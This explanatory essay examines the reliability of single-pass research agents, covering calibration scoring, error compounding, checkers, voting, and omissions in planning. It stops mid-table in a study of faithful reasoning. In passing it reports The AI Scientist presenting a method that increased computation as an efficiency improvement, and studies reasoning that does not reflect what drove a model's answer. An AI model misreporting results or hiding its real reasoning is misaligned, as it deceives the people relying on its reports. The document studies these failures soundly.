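# Reliability of AI research and recommendations when one model plans, researches, interprets and grades its own work

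## One model doing four jobs

A research agent is a language model that searches, reads and writes a report over many steps, with little or no human help. Companies sell such agents under names like "deep research". OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) presented an early one, which takes a single request and returns a report with citations 5 to 30 minutes later. Google's documentation for a current product, *Gemini Deep Research agent*, describes much the same service. People ask these agents for help with decisions as well as questions of fact. OpenAI's launch examples include a review of how gases dissolve in glassy polymers and a recommendation of countries in which to launch a translation app.

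In many of these systems, one model decides what to look up, looks it up, interprets the findings and, if asked, states how confident it is. Each step builds on the ones before it, so an early mistake can affect everything later, and the model is judging its own work when it states its confidence. Builders can instead give the steps to separate model calls, or have a person or program check the results before the answer goes out. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026) announced Microsoft's Critique, in which a second model reviews the first model's draft. Whether such arrangements make reports more accurate, or their stated confidence better founded, is an empirical question, and the evidence is hard to interpret without some exact terms.

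### From question to report

Suppose a city asks a research agent whether its next bus order should be battery-electric. No web page answers this, so the agent breaks it into sub-questions about what the buses cost to buy, how far they run on a charge in winter, whether the depot's grid connection can charge them, and what they cost to run. It searches on each, opens pages, notes figures, and searches again when a page is useless. Then it writes a report that recommends for or against electric buses.

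The sample logs that OpenAI published at the launch illustrate the middle of this process. For a question about a compound in a 2012 journal article, the model alternates between searching and opening pages, with short notes in between. When a page seems to be blocked, it considers looking for a cached copy, and later it broadens the search. A log of the agent's plans, searches, notes and conclusions is a research record, which papers often call a trajectory.

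*Deep Research*, a survey by Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), divides a deep research system into query planning, information acquisition, memory management and answer generation. *From Fluent to Verifiable*, by Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), describes a sequence of planning, execution, synthesis and review. Neither scheme includes a separate step for stating how sure the system is. Shi and colleagues do mention calibrated uncertainty, but as a standard for judging the most ambitious systems, which propose hypotheses and run experiments. A city deciding how to spend its bus budget also needs to know how sure the system is. When assessing reliability, it helps to define each job by its inputs and outputs, and to count grading confidence as a separate job.

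| Job | Input | Output | In the bus case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | The question | Sub-questions | Purchase price, winter range, depot grid connection, running cost |
| Researching | Sub-questions | Sources, with the passages that bear on each sub-question | A price list, another city's winter trial, the utility's connection terms, a bus operator's accounts |
| Interpreting | Sources | Conclusions and advice | "The range covers the short routes in January; order electric buses for those" |
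| Grading | Conclusions | A confidence grade | "80% confident that the range covers the short routes" |

Memory management is not in the table because it supports all four jobs and produces no output for the reader. The jobs also don't always happen in the order of the rows. For example, an agent that finds the utility's terms unclear may return to planning halfway through the research and add a sub-question about the cost of a new transformer.

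Separating research from interpretation takes some care, because the model may do both in one sentence of its notes. It is researching when it finds a manufacturer's range figure, and interpreting when it decides whether the city can use that figure, measured on a mild day, to predict range on a hilly route in January.

Grading works best on claims, meaning single statements that can each be checked separately. For example, someone can check whether the depot's present connection can charge 40 buses overnight. Advice that the city should buy electric buses is harder to grade, because it depends partly on how much the city cares about clean air, quiet streets and this year's budget. If an agent attaches a confidence grade to such advice anyway, the reader should ask which claims the grade covers.

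### What makes a pass single

A model's context is all the text available to it when it writes its next words, including its instructions, the pages it has opened and its own earlier output. The model can use only this text and what it retains from training.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, give a formal account of how this text grows. Write h_t for the history at step t. The model picks an action a_t, such as a search, on the basis of that history. The environment, here the web, returns an observation o_t. The system then appends both to the history, and the next step begins:

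a_t = π(h_t)

o_t = E(a_t)

h_(t+1) = h_t followed by (a_t, o_t)

The symbol π stands for the model's rule for choosing actions, and E for the environment's response. The first history, h_0, contains only the task, which in the bus case is the city's question. If the model notes at step 12 that winter range is no problem, the history from step 13 on includes that note alongside the web pages, and the model reads both as text before it writes more.

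Contexts have a size limit. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a system with a limit of 200,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Its lead agent saves its plan outside the context in case the text exceeds the limit and the system cuts it. The research record can therefore include pages that are no longer in the model's context.

A "single pass" here means that one model does all four jobs in one continuous session, and nothing outside the session checks the work before the answer goes out. The model may run sixty web searches or none, and it may reread and correct its own draft. Anthropic's rule of thumb for its own agents is 3 to 10 tool calls (searches and the like) for simple fact-finding, and hard questions take many more. Kim and colleagues similarly define a single-agent system as one model instance controlling one sequential loop, and the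 system still counts as single-agent if the model reflects on its own work inside that loop. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) has a similar definition, in which all control and planning stay within one decision-making unit.

A run by a single agent is a single pass only if there are no outside checks. Google's agent has an optional setting called collaborative planning, which lets the user amend or approve a research plan before any research starts. A run with this setting still uses one agent, but it is no longer a single pass because a person has checked the plan.

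A staged system gives the jobs to separate model calls, each with instructions for its own job, with or without checks between them. The same model may answer every call. A single pass may also involve many calls, since a program can send the growing history back to the model at each step, but those calls don't have separate instructions for each job. A buyer cannot always tell a staged system from a single pass, because a product that looks like one agent may run several stages behind one interface.

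### Splitting, separate contexts and checking

Builders who move away from the single pass can split the work, give each part its own context, or add a checker. These changes are easy to confuse because products often combine them.

Splitting the work only means that separate calls do separate jobs. Willison's *Building effective agents* summarises a guide by Anthropic in which the simplest version is called "prompt chaining". For example, one call writes a document and a second translates it. For the bus order, one call could write the sub-questions, another could search, another could draw the conclusions and a last one could grade them. But if the program passes the full transcript along each time, the calls still share one context, and the grading call reads every note and every step of the argument that led to the conclusion, just as a single model would have done.

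With separate contexts, each part of the system has only some of the text. In Anthropic's system, a lead agent plans the research and starts several subagents, which search in parallel in their own contexts and send back their findings. A subagent working on winter range would never receive the bus prices, and the lead agent would receive a condensed finding about range without the pages behind it. The separation is only partial, because the lead agent also puts the findings together, so planning and interpreting share a context.

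A checker is a model, program or person that judges a piece of work before later steps use it. Willison lists one model checking another's work as a separate pattern from chaining and delegating. A check need not bring in a new context. In Google's collaborative planning, the same conversation continues after the user approves the plan. A checker can also see too much of what the author saw. According to Rasheed and colleagues, reviewer agents often share the writer's trail of evidence, so they test whether the report is consistent with itself and miss errors made earlier. Such a reviewer could confirm that the bus recommendation follows from the notes but miss that the notes list a summer range figure as a winter one.

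An extra step is not always a check, either. Anthropic's system ends with a separate agent that goes through the report and the documents to find where each citation belongs. Linking claims to sources makes them easier to check later, but it is a different task from deciding whether a claim may stay in the report.

If a system that splits the work, separates contexts and adds a reviewer beats a single pass, the comparison does not show which change helped. Perhaps none did, since the extra calls also use more computation, and a single pass with the same amount of computation might have done as well.

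### Scoring a confidence grade

One report is not enough to judge how well the agent grades its own work. Suppose the agent is 80% confident that the range covers the short routes in January, and the range falls short in the first cold week. The grade may still have been a good one, because claims at 80% should fail one time in five. Judging the grades requires many claims, each marked right or wrong afterwards, so that a reader can check whether about 80% of the claims graded at 80% were right.

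Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the statements turn out right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: of 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.8, one expects 80 to be correct. In symbols, perfect calibration means

P(correct | stated confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

Guo and colleagues were writing about programs that classify images and documents, but the definition also applies to the claims in a report. Grades in words, such as "high confidence", must first be converted to numbers.

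No finite set of claims can test that equation at every value of p. The usual way out is to sort the claims into groups, or bins, with similar stated confidence, and to compare two numbers within each group: the average stated confidence and the share of claims that were right. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, with each group weighted by its size:

ECE = sum over groups of (claims in group ÷ all claims) × |share right − average stated confidence|

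Suppose the city has checked 100 claims from the agent's reports. The agent stated 60 of them at 90% confidence, and 42 of those were right. That is 70%, a gap of 0.20. It stated the other 40 at 60%, and 22 were right. That is 55%, a gap of 0.05. So

ECE = 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.12 + 0.02 = 0.14.

On average, the stated confidence is off by 14 percentage points. The agent is overconfident in both groups, but the formula ignores the direction of a gap, so an agent that was too cautious by the same amounts would also get 0.14. The average also doesn't show that most of the error comes from the claims at 90%, which the city would be most likely to act on without checking. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) describes ECE as the measure that scientific publications usually report. For risk-averse users, it adds the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any group and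 is 0.20 in the example.

Small samples need caution. A perfectly calibrated agent would get about 24 of the 40 less confident claims right, give or take three, so a count of 22 is no evidence of poor calibration. It would get about 54 of the 60 confident claims right, give or take about two, and 42 is far outside that range. These ranges assume the claims are independent, but claims in one report often rest on the same source and fail together, which makes chance swings larger.

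An agent can be accurate and still be poorly calibrated, or the reverse. Suppose one agent gets 95 of 100 claims right but states each with 60% confidence. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.35. Another agent gets 55 of 100 right and states each with 55% confidence. Its ECE is zero, but nearly half of its claims are false, and its identical grades don't help the city tell which ones.

The Brier score combines both qualities. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the claim was right and 0 if it was wrong, so lower is better. A correct claim at 90% scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and a false one scores 0.81, so confident mistakes raise the average sharply. The accurate but underconfident agent scores 0.17, which is better than the perfectly calibrated agent's score of about 0.25.

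The agent with the 100 checked claims also scores 0.25:

(42 × 0.01 + 18 × 0.81 + 22 × 0.16 + 18 × 0.36) ÷ 100 = 0.25

It would have got the same score by answering "50%" to everything. If it had stated 70% and 55% for the same two groups of claims, its ECE would have dropped to zero, but its Brier score only to 0.225, because the same 36 claims would still have been false. A better Brier score after a change to a system therefore doesn't prove that its calibration improved, since the system may simply have started to get more things right.

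## How one mistake affects the steps after it

Suppose the agent in the bus case records a manufacturer's range figure without noticing that the test took place on a mild day. Its later steps can all be sound and its advice still wrong. It compares the figure with the length of each route, finds that the short routes are within range, recommends electric buses for them, and states high confidence because the comparison was easy. Simple arithmetic partly determines how often a report goes wrong like this, but so do things the arithmetic leaves out, such as whether the agent notices the mistake later or makes further mistakes because of it.

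### The arithmetic of a chain

Let p be the probability that a step is right, given that every step before it was right. If the answer needs all n steps and nothing repairs a failed one, then

P(all n steps right) = p × p × … × p = p^n.

If an agent has a 90% chance of doing each of the four jobs correctly, its chance of getting all four right is 0.9^4 = 0.66, so about one report in three is flawed. This calculation simplifies by treating the grade as either right or wrong. Without the grading job, the conclusion has a 0.9^3 = 0.73 chance of being right. An agent that stated 90% confidence because its last step looked 90% certain would be overconfident by 17 percentage points.

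Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to ask how long a chain can get before the chance of a flawless run falls to some level s:

n = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

For an even chance of success (s = 0.5), a chain can have about 7 steps at an accuracy of 0.9 per step, 69 at 0.99, and 693 at 0.999. When accuracy is near perfect, cutting the error rate to a tenth allows a chain about ten times as long, so small gains per step matter a great deal for an agent that runs sixty searches.

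The condition "given that every step before it was right" is easy to lose. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, show that the product is exact with these conditional probabilities, however strongly the steps affect one another. It can be far off with each step's average accuracy over all runs, clean or not. In their example, one coin toss decides two steps. If both steps succeed on heads, each succeeds half the time and the product is 1/4, but they succeed together half the time. If one succeeds on heads and the other on tails, the product is still 1/4 and they never succeed together. For two steps with average accuracies p₁ and p₂, and a correlation ρ between their outcomes,

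P(both right) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

If each step succeeds 0.9 of the time on average, the chance that both succeed is 0.81 + 0.09ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their successes. In research the correlation is probably positive, because a hard question makes both the searching and the interpreting more likely to fail. Multiplying the averages then underestimates the chance that both steps succeed. Lin and colleagues found this pattern with both models they tested in ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks. In chains of linked questions, they found a positive correlation in only one of four set-ups, and it was very weak.

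A falling success rate also doesn't prove that later steps are harder. Serval (2026) points out in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* that a constant error rate produces the same sort of declining curve as a rising one. Telling them apart requires counting the errors at each step among the runs still correct at that point.

### Adding a checker

Now put a checker after each job. It catches a share d of the errors, and the system fixes every error it catches before the next job starts. The chance that a job passes on an error falls from 1 − p to (1 − p)(1 − d), so

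P(all n jobs right) = [1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)]^n.

If each job is done correctly 90% of the time (p = 0.9) and 70% of errors are caught before they are passed on (d = 0.7), each job passes on an error 3% of the time. The probability that the whole report is right after four jobs is then 0.97^4, or about 0.89.

A checker may also make the same mistake as the author. For example, both may read a range of 250 km and fail to ask at what temperature. If the checker shares half of the errors it would otherwise have caught, d drops to 0.35. Each job then passes on an error 6.5% of the time and the result is 0.935^4 = 0.76, so more than half of the benefit is lost. How many errors real checkers share with authors has to be measured, and it may depend on what the checker sees and which model does the checking.

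These figures assume that the checker never spoils correct work. If it instead rejects a share f of the correct results, and a wrong result replaces each one, a job ends up right with probability p(1 − f) + (1 − p)d. The table shows how much even a small f lowers this probability.

| Four jobs, each right 90% of the time before checking | Each job after checking | All four jobs |
|---|---|---|
| No checker | 0.90 | 0.66 |
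| Checker catches 70% of errors | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Same checker, but half of those errors are shared | 0.935 | 0.76 |
| Checker catches 70% of errors and spoils 5% of correct results | 0.925 | 0.73 |

The checker stops improving accuracy once it spoils as many correct results as it fixes wrong ones, which happens when pf = (1 − p)d. For p = 0.9 and d = 0.7, it reaches that point when it spoils about 8% of correct results. For a model that is right 99% of the time, with the same d, the limit is 0.7%. A checker that helps a weak model can therefore harm a strong one, because more of the strong model's results are correct and could be spoiled.

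The formula also assumes that every repair succeeds, but in practice a repair is often just another attempt, which can fail too. If the second attempt is right 90% of the time, independently of the first, checking after every job raises each job's chance of being right to 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.963 and the whole report's to 0.86. With a single check at the end that catches 70% of flawed reports and has the agent redo each of them from the start, the report's chance is 0.81, because the rerun is right only 66% of the time. The early checks work better because each repair has less to redo, even though both checkers are equally good at finding errors.

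### What real research records contain

The formula wrongly treats any error as fatal, and data that Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected for *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* show how far off that assumption is. They gave 465 tasks from three public benchmarks to each of three models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5). Each model ran every task in two agent frameworks, which are programs that supply a model with tools and manage its steps. They used the resulting 2,790 research records to build a benchmark called TELBench.

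They divided each record into spans, which are stretches of work with one immediate aim, such as checking a date. Two language models flagged possible errors, and human experts checked these against the record. A span counts as a harmful error if it introduces, relies on or finalises a mistaken or unsupported judgement that affects the path to the answer. Failed searches, tentative guesses and mistakes the agent recovered from do not count.

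By this standard, 67.7% of the records contain a harmful error, including 97.3% of those that ended in a wrong answer and 36.9% of those that ended in a right one. These figures imply that about half of the runs failed, and that runs with a harmful error still reached the right answer about 27% of the time, compared with about 96% for runs without one. The formula would have put the 27% at zero.

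A mistake in one step doesn't always make the final answer wrong, because the answer may not depend on every step. If the buses cannot cover the routes even on a mild day, a mistake about running costs doesn't change the recommendation. An answer can also be right by luck. In one of the published cases, the agent names the correct essay in reply to a question about the essay's author's career, but the agent's evidence doesn't support the identification, so a reader who relied on its reasoning would still have been misled.

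Recovery is another reason the formula is too pessimistic. If the agent repairs a share r of its own errors before they do harm, r has the same effect in the calculation as d does for a checker. The TELBench corpus gives no estimate of r because its annotators left out recovered mistakes.

Wang, Feng and colleagues found that error rates differed greatly between kinds of work. They calculated the rate for each kind by dividing its error spans by all its spans. Retrieval, the most common activity, had an error rate of 2.9%. The rate was 60.5% for decision-making, which includes comparing candidates and choosing one, and 51.8% for finalisation, the writing of the final answer. Of the four jobs, researching was frequent but low-risk, and most of the risk was in interpreting.

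Part of this contrast comes from how errors are defined. A search that misses the decisive page is not counted as an error, and the annotators would instead mark the later span where the agent commits to an answer without that page. The rate for finalisation also includes the effects of earlier mistakes, because a span that only repeats a wrong conclusion in the final answer counts as an error. The rates therefore show where agents commit to something wrong, which is not always where the problem started. The tasks also have short factual answers, unlike a recommendation on buses, and all three models date from 2025.

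Gaps in the evidence were the most common type of error, but runs that contained them failed less often than runs with some rarer types. These include skipping a check on one of the question's conditions, searching among the wrong candidates, and sticking to an early guess.

In one case, an early wrong guess about a snooker match misdirected the rest of the run. The question asked for the total points in a match, described by its scoring pattern, the year the losing player turned professional and the date the referee was promoted. The agent settled on the 2021 UK Championship final before checking these conditions. It found that Zhao Xintong had turned professional in 2016 and accepted this as meeting the condition on the losing player, although Zhao had won the match. It then spent several more spans looking for the promotion date of that match's referee. Most of these searches were reasonable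 ways to check that match, but the agent should have been looking for a different one, and it failed to find the right answer.

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes a general pattern in which later steps reuse an early mistake as if it were correct, so the result can be internally consistent but still wrong.

The record of a run often contains evidence that could expose the mistake before the run fails. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems back to the earliest mistake that led to each failure. The median mistake came 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the mistake and the visible failure was 67% of the run's length. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the mistake before the run failed, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. In 31% of all runs,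 an agent or tool flagged a problem, but no response removed the error.

These numbers are weak evidence of how often agents recover in general, because the sample contains only failures and so excludes runs in which an agent noticed its mistake and went on to succeed. The annotator was also a language model, Claude, with one instance reading each record. In 37 of the 88 runs where humans had labelled the decisive mistake, Claude placed the origin of the failure earlier. The two labels don't necessarily conflict, since the first mistake and the last chance to avoid failure can be different steps. Still, the result suggests that checks placed only near the end of a run would come long after most of these mistakes.

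### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

A wrong figure can carry through a whole chain of steps even if the model makes no second mistake. Serval showed this with a small model, Qwen3-8B, on a ledger task that involved numbering records in order. At about step 100, Serval added ten to the number in the model's previous line. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting correctly from the wrong number and never returned to the true one. This agrees with the formula, since one early error was enough and the later steps added no further error. When an exact reminder of the true count preceded every later record, all 20 runs returned to the true count within two steps.

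Other experiments show that errors also make new errors more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. Each turn, they named a word and the model had to add its number to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet for Qwen3-32B, the best model in this test, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. For a model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns to fall that low.

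To find out why a model's accuracy falls over a long task, Sinha and colleagues replaced its earlier answers with ones they had written themselves, and varied how many were wrong. They counted a turn as right if the model changed the previous total by the correct amount, even if that total was wrong. With a fully correct history, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, which suggests that the length of the text is one cause. But accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. They attribute this to training, which teaches models to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of errors is likely to continue with errors.

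Larger models stayed accurate for longer, and those with more than 200 billion parameters were close to perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors. Their accuracy still fell as errors in the history increased. Turning on "thinking", a mode in which the model writes out its reasoning before each answer, removed this effect in Qwen3 models. They did equally well at turn 100 even if every earlier answer was wrong, and their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers. For models without this mode, deleting older turns from the context reduced the effect.

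Today's research agents mostly use models that reason in this way, but earlier mistakes may still affect them. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 such models on up to eight tasks in mathematics, science, code and puzzles. They chose problems that strong open models solved only some of the time, placed one or two of the failed attempts in the context, and told the model being tested to verify each attempt before writing its own solution. The table gives the results for 13 problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, with 16 answers per problem.

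| Model | Correct with no attempt in context | With one wrong attempt | With two wrong attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88% | 82% | 83% |
| Nemotron-32B | 78% | 62% | 51% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 67% | 55% | 40% |
| Qwen3-32B | 55% | 31% | 31% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 52% | 19% | 21% |

Cheng and colleagues put the typical drop at 10 to 20%. The strongest models' scores fell least. GPT-5 lost at most about 6 percentage points on any of the four mathematics sets, and Gemini 3 Pro lost at most about 4. These sets have so few problems that drops of that size may be due to chance, and Cheng and colleagues did not run the two models on the other tasks because of the cost. The open models' large drops are much too consistent and too big to be due to chance. On a set of 132 hard science questions, GPT-OSS-20B's score fell from 47% to 17% when its context included one wrong attempt.

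In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers with arithmetic operations to make 24, so a program can measure how similar two solutions are in structure. Solutions written after a wrong attempt were also more similar to it than solutions written without one. Telling the model outright that the attempt was wrong did not prevent most scores from dropping. When the models had themselves correctly judged the attempt to be wrong, Nemotron models returned to about their normal accuracy or exceeded it, while GPT-OSS-20B stayed far below its normal accuracy.

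Qwen3 models with thinking were unaffected in the running-sum test but badly affected in this one, so the difference probably lies in the task. In the running sum, the model could work out the new turn without consulting its old answers. Cheng and colleagues asked it to read a full attempt at the same problem and judge it. A research agent's task is more like the second, because the agent has to read its own notes and build on them. Sinha and colleagues also reviewed published annotations of failed agent runs and estimated that about 20% of the failures on GAIA, one of the benchmarks in the TELBench corpus, resembled self-conditioning. The estimate is rough because they judged the cases by hand and the annotations were made for another purpose. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) likewise reports that an error at one step made an error at the next more likely.

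After the first error, later steps become less reliable and the agent becomes less likely to recover, so errors should come in clusters. This doesn't lower the chance of a flawless run as the formula defines it, because p already assumes that every earlier step was correct. In the TELBench records, 17.4% of the spans in failed runs were errors, compared with 6.3% in successful runs. That difference is consistent with clustering, but harder tasks could also produce it, and so could a single mistake repeated across several spans.

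Catching an error may not be enough to protect later steps if the faulty text stays in the context. Cheng and colleagues had the model filter the wrong attempt first, keeping only the steps that seemed correct and useful. On the science questions, this raised GPT-OSS-20B's score from 17% to 44%, close to the 47% it scored with no attempt in the context. On a code task, filtering raised the score only from 42% to 50%, compared with 61% with no attempt in the context. They also trained the model to start afresh whenever it judged an attempt to be wrong, which helped but made it worse at using correct attempts.

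### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) shows how much checking can achieve under ideal conditions. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time has practically no chance of finishing without a mistake.

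The system used a small model, gpt-4.1-mini, and each call handled a single move. The call received only the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. Several calls answered the same step, and the system accepted an answer once it had three more votes than any other. It threw away replies that were too long or in the wrong format, because these were more often wrong. The system completed all the moves correctly.

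If the right answer competes with a single wrong one, and the votes are independent, an answer that needs a lead of k votes gives

P(all n steps right) = [1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)^k]^(−n).

For p = 0.999, k = 3 and a million steps, this is about 0.999. For the four jobs at p = 0.9, it would be 0.99, which is higher than the 0.66 for a single pass and the result for any checker in the table above. Research questions rarely meet the conditions this requires.

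Voting requires a way to tell whether two answers are the same. In the puzzle, a program can compare two moves exactly. But two readings of another city's winter trial will rarely match word for word, so another model has to judge whether they agree, and it can be wrong. The puzzle's current position also contains everything the next call needs to know. A half-finished inquiry includes doubts about sources and reasons for dropping a line of search, which are hard to summarize without losing something important.

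Meyerson and colleagues also supplied the strategy, so they tested only what they call execution (carrying out a plan), not insight (coming up with one). When a city asks about electric buses, the agent has no complete list of steps to follow. It has to choose the sub-questions itself, and the later steps depend on what it finds in the earlier ones.

Above all, voting requires the right answer to be the most common one. Suppose 60% of calls mistake the mild-day range for a winter range and 40% do not. Requiring a lead of three votes then cuts the chance of the right answer from 40% to 23%, and a larger lead cuts it further. In the puzzle, errors were nearly independent: when Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 sampled steps, no step went wrong both times. Yet even there, one step needed 18 rounds of voting because the model had repeated trouble with the same position. Calls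 that all read the same misleading page are much more likely to go wrong together. Voting also helped only slightly in Sinha and colleagues' running-sum task, where the model's earlier answers stayed in its context.

Some parts of an inquiry resemble the puzzle, such as copying a price from a table or converting a fuel cost into another currency. Their answers are short, a program can compare them, and most model calls return the right one. For less tidy work, Meyerson and colleagues have begun to test a version in which models also propose and vote on ways to split the task. They report promising results for multiplying large numbers, though every piece of that task still has one exact answer.

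## Splitting the question

A research agent has to choose its own sub-questions, and a single instruction can be enough to produce them. *Search for Coverage* (2026) includes a prompt instructing a model to write ten varied sub-questions that each make sense alone and together cover the whole request.

A plain list of sub-questions doesn't show which ones have to be answered first. The system described in *PANINI-DR* (Turali, Rajesh and colleagues, 2026) therefore records how the sub-questions depend on one another. In the paper's example, the question is how old the US president's wife was when the Camp David Accords were signed. The planner writes the sub-question "When was [wife] born?", and the system fills in Rosalynn Carter's name once it has identified her. The plan also states what kind of answer is needed, here a date. In the bus case, the depot's power demand depends on how much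 energy the buses use on a winter day, so the agent should work that out before checking whether the grid connection is large enough.

### How a plan goes wrong

Suppose the plan covers price, range and running costs but leaves out the grid connection. The agent finds the right price list, reads the winter trial correctly and makes no arithmetic mistakes. Every claim in its report is true, but it wrongly recommends 40 electric buses, and the city learns after signing the contract that the depot can charge only 12 of them overnight.

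Smaller omissions are common even when the user specifies what to include. *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark of everyday research tasks with around 20 scoring criteria each, describes fluent reports that address the broad topic but leave out requested figures, dates or special cases.

A plan can also drop a restriction. If the city asks about buses for its existing depot, a sub-question about charging at new depots will bring back accurate information that doesn't apply. *LifeSearch* found that agents sometimes used current web data although the task set an earlier cutoff date. Restrictions can disappear after planning too, and the next section gives figures for how often agents neglect them. Rasheed and colleagues describe a case in which The AI Scientist, a system that runs its own machine-learning experiments, was supposed to reduce computation while keeping accuracy. Its new method increased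 both, but the resulting paper presented it as an improvement in training efficiency. Rasheed and colleagues blame the way such systems handle restrictions. They store them as ordinary text in a growing context and don't check later work against them.

Finally, a sub-question may assume its own answer. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) contrasts the neutral "Where did fortune cookies originate?" with "Which province in China did fortune cookies come from?" In a bus plan, "How much will the city save on running costs?" assumes that the city will save something. Often the assumption comes from the user. In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) labelled 100 questions people had asked chatbots and found a false assumption in about 13.

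Such an assumption can change what an agent finds. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, gave models questions about invented people and events and a small collection of documents to search. In one condition, the user said they believed a wrong answer and asked the model to check it. Accuracy fell by 43.5 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 42 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 34 for Qwen3-Next. It fell by 15 to 22 points for three other models, and Xiao and Yu detected no drop for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5.

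Luna's problems began with its searches. The share of runs in which they returned any document supporting the right answer fell by 55.5 percentage points. Its queries tended to repeat the suggested name, and the search tool matched keywords, so a better search engine might have reduced the drop. Hypotheses that the models wrote themselves had smaller and less consistent effects, which is somewhat reassuring for research done in a single pass. In a staged system, though, the call that does the searching receives the plan as an instruction, and it may treat an assumption in that plan more like a user's suggestion than like its own guess.

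### Why later checks miss an omission

A claim check tests sentences in the report against the evidence, and a citation check tests the links between those sentences and their sources. If the plan never included the grid connection, the report contains no sentence or citation about it, so neither check can detect the omission.

In the formula from the previous section, such a checker has d = 0 for omissions, however good it is at finding other errors. Suppose the agent does each of the four jobs correctly 90% of the time, and checks catch 70% of errors in every job except planning, where they catch none. The chance of a fully correct report is then 0.9 × 0.97³ = 0.82, compared with 0.89 if the checks worked equally well on the plan. Even perfect checks on the other three jobs could not raise it above 0.90. Turali and colleagues, whose system uses a separate agent to verify each finding, acknowledge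 that checking findings one by one cannot guarantee that the plan covers everything the question needs.

Keeping the plan as structured data solves part of the problem. In *MuninAI* (2026), a research system for small scientific groups, every note carries the identifier of a sub-question, and each section of the report collects its notes by identifier. The system can therefore show the user which sub-questions it failed to resolve. But a sub-question missing from the plan has no identifier, so it gets no notes or section and isn't listed as unresolved.

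Finding an omission requires a list of questions from outside the report. *Don't Stop Early* (2026) describes building such a list for reports that help sales staff prepare for a customer. The researchers wrote 90 questions from expert knowledge and company data, then added 83 by having a language model analyse reports from three deep research systems. Annotators kept the 104 questions they all considered relevant, and their suggestions brought the total to 124. That much work makes sense for a benchmark that will score many reports, but a city with one question about buses needs a method that takes less work.

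### One context or several

After planning, the model can answer the sub-questions in one continuous text or answer each in a separate context. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods on an early model related to Claude 1.3.

With one context, the model writes a sub-question, answers it, writes the next one, and continues until it has enough to answer the original question. Everything it has written so far stays in view, along with the user's full request. With separate contexts, the work goes like this:

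1. One call reads the original question and writes a list of sub-questions. Some contain a reference to the answer of another sub-question.
2. The program sends each sub-question that has no such reference to a new context. The model sees that sub-question, with general instructions and examples, and nothing else about the task.
3. The answers go back to the planning call, which fills in the references and removes or rewrites sub-questions. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the planning call signals that it is done.
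4. A final call reads the original question and the full list of sub-questions and answers, and chooses an answer.

The experiment used 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four sets, which the model answered without searching. Radhakrishnan and colleagues wanted to know whether the model's written reasoning was faithful, meaning that it reflected how the model actually reached its answer. They couldn't observe that process directly, so they tested faithfulness indirectly.

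Two tests added a bias to the prompt. In one, the user suggested a wrong answer, and in the other, the correct answer to every worked example was option A. The model never mentioned either bias in the reasoning the researchers inspected, so a drop in accuracy meant that something other than the stated reasoning had influenced the answer. Two further tests altered the reasoning itself. The researchers either had the model insert a mistake into one step and continue from there, or cut the reasoning short, and then checked whether the answer changed. If the answer rarely changes, the model probably wasn't relying on what it wrote.

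| | Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | Sub-questions in one context | Sub-questions in separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Change when the user suggests a wrong answer | −21.3 points | −29.1 points | −9.2 points |
| Change when every example has answer A | −1.2 points | −2.8 points | +2.1 points |
| Answers that change after an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
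| Sensitivity to shortened reasoning (higher means the model used more of it) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |

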